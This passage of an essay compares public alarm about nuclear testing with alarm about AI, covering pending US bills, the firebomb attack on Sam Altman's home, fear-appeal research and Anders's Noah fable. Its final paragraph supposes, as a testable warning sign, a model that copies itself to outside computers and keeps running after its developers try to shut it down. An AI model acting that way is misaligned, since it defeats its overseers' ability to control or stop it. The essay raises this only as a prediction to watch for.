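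By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for eighteen months.

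### Where the two histories match

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 1945–46, led by scientists from the bomb project | 2023, led by AI researchers and company heads |
| Lull or reaction | 1947–53 | 2024–25 |
| Event that revived the alarm | Fallout from the test of March 1954 | The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, 2026 |
| American opinion after the revival | 63% for stopping tests if others did (1957) | 64% say AI is developing too fast (2026) |
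| Result | Treaty in 1963, nine years after the revival | Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, three months after the resignation |

In both cases insiders raised the alarm, concern did not grow as the technology advanced, and a particular event did more than general arguments to revive it. Kuboyama's death and the break-in were both tiny compared with what people feared, but each had a named victim. This supports Anders's view that people respond to what they can picture, though it counts against his gloomier belief that nothing could alert them to the danger.

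The differences between the two receptions are as large as the similarities. In 1945 the public welcomed the atomic bomb as a weapon that had ended a war, and doubts came later. Many people distrusted AI from the beginning, even though more than a billion now use it. Unlike the bomb, AI helps people with everyday tasks such as writing letters. Someone who relies on it every day may find it hard to fear, or may notice its faults sooner than someone who only reads about it in the newspaper.

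Opponents have also questioned the motives of those giving the warnings, but on opposite grounds. In the 1950s and 1960s they accused test-ban campaigners of helping Moscow, and in 1960 a Senate committee summoned the chemist Linus Pauling to explain how he had collected the signatures of thousands of scientists. Today opponents accuse those who warn about AI of helping AI companies. This charge sounds more plausible when some of the people giving the warnings own shares in those companies.

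Fallout could also be measured, and everyone understood what a nuclear test was. There is no agreed measurement of how close AI is to escaping control, so legislators have less evidence to guide their decisions. The nuclear campaigners eventually filled the streets, whereas demonstrations against AI up to 2025 usually drew dozens or hundreds of people. One outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 attracted about sixty. In 2026, concern about AI appears mainly in polls, online posts and bills. Answering a poll may commit people to very little, as when Germans rejected nuclear arms but re-elected Adenauer.

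### Whether the warnings encourage violence

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, and two days later there was gunfire at the same house. The firebomb hurt nobody. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder over the first attack. An online account in his name had discussed human extinction by AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though investigators said they still had work to do on that material.

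A White House official said that "doomers" should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology and described the suspect as a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and denied that he had ever been a member. PauseAI said he had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which moderators had flagged as ambiguous.

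Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". In response, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes him from 2015 calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If extinction warnings incite attacks, some of the people responsible run AI companies.

The belief that AI may kill everybody is very far from sufficient to produce violence. Quinnipiac's 73 percent corresponds to nearly 200 million American adults, and almost none of them has attacked anyone. The belief can still matter, because one person in 200 million is enough to throw a firebomb, and somebody who thinks a few engineers are about to kill his family can easily work out the argument from self-defence without reading Anders.

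If the danger is real, silence about it would be a poor way to prevent violence. The people who warn of it can more usefully explain why the argument for violence fails. An attacker cannot stop a technology that several companies and countries are developing, and he makes it easier to treat peaceful critics as suspects. Yudkowsky has a harder time making this case than most, because he wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant that states should enforce a treaty, as they enforce other laws, and he opposes private violence. The distinction is sound, but Anders's career shows that a philosopher can start by demanding that governments act and, after they disappoint him, end by telling individuals to act instead.

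### Does fear make people act?

Anders wanted fear to drive people "into the streets". Psychologists have tested more modest versions of that hope in experiments on fear appeals, messages that describe a danger in order to change what people do. Tannenbaum, Hepler, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles with 27,372 participants. They measured the effect of each message as

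*d = (M*<sub>fear</sub> *− M*<sub>control</sub>*) / SD*

where the two *M*s are the average scores, for attitudes, intentions or behaviour, of people who did and did not receive the frightening message, and *SD* is the spread of scores within a group. The average *d* was 0.29. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a person who received the message would score higher than one who did not about 58 percent of the time, against 50 percent if the message had no effect.

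Frightening messages therefore work, but their effect is small. Messages that also told people what they could do about the danger had a larger effect (0.43, or about 62 percent) than those that did not (0.21, or about 56 percent). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear made things worse, which counts against the worry that frightened people become fatalistic. But in 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had looked at a much smaller set of experiments, which varied both the threat and people's sense that they could do something about it, and found that threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act.

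Most of this research concerns health warnings, which people can act on themselves, for example by giving up cigarettes. A citizen frightened of AI cannot switch off a data centre. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear was better at getting people to take one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than actions they must repeat. This suggests that fear would be less effective at getting people to follow Anders's Commandments, which require them to renew their resolve every morning. A test-ban petition, which people had to sign only once, may have suited the public better.

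Vlasceanu, Doell, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, came closer to the present question by studying a danger that no individual can remove. They tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about climate change increased willingness to share information online the most, by about 12 percentage points. But no intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and some led them to do less. Writing a letter to somebody in a future generation raised support for climate policies the most, by 2.6 points.

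People reposted Coxon's post about 164,000 times, roughly once per thousand views, and even a repost takes almost no effort. The letters to the future would have encouraged Anders more, since he wanted people to treat those not yet born as neighbours, though the gain of 2.6 points is small.

### Noah in mourning

Anders knew that repeating a warning could make people stop listening to it. In 1961 he wrote a fable about this, "The Mourned Future", which the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later made better known. Noah has repeatedly warned his neighbours of the flood, but nobody will help him build the ark. So he puts on mourning clothes, which religious law allows only for people who have lost a close relative, and goes out into the street. Pollmann notes that Noah is counting on his neighbours' vices, including curiosity, superstition and pleasure in other people's misfortunes.

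They gather round and ask who has died. Noah says they have. They ask when, and he answers that it was tomorrow. Nobody will be left to mourn them after the flood, so he has reversed the order of time and is mourning them while they can still hear him. Then he goes home. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the prophecy may become false. Later a roofer comes, says it is raining over the mountains, and offers to help too.

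Noah speaks of the deaths as certain because he hopes to be wrong. Anders said the same of his own work: "I have published these words in order to keep them from becoming true". He therefore rejected the usual practice of judging a forecast by whether it comes true. If a warning of extinction succeeds, the deaths never happen, and the person who gave it seems to have frightened people for nothing.

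How much does survival really count against a warning? Suppose people first give it a chance *a* of being right. If it is right, disaster will follow with probability *q* unless somebody acts, and action prevents a fraction *s* of those disasters. After the danger period has passed without disaster, the chance that the warning was right is

*a[1 − q(1 − s)] / (a[1 − q(1 − s)] + 1 − a)*

If a warning has a 50 percent chance of being right, and ignoring a correct warning leads to disaster 90 percent of the time, then the chance that it was right falls to about 9 percent when people ignore it and nothing happens. If they act on it, and action prevents the disaster nine times in ten, the chance falls only to 48 percent. Survival after effective action is almost no evidence that the warning was mistaken, yet people often treat the two cases alike.

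Anyone who predicts a catastrophe can claim afterwards that the prediction prevented it, and Anders offers no way to tell such a false prophet from Noah. Warnings of extinction can't be tested the way warnings about fallout were. Fallout did harm by degrees, and strontium in children's teeth rose with the nuclear tests and fell after the test ban treaty, so scientists could show that the warning had been right about the cause.

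The roofer suggests a partial answer, because he has seen rain over the mountains and does not rely on Noah's word alone. People who warn about AI could likewise say in advance what early signs of danger they expect, and by what date. One such sign might be a model that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its developers try to shut it down. If several of these predictions failed, the public would have a good reason to trust the people making them less, without having to wait to see whether the catastrophe happens.
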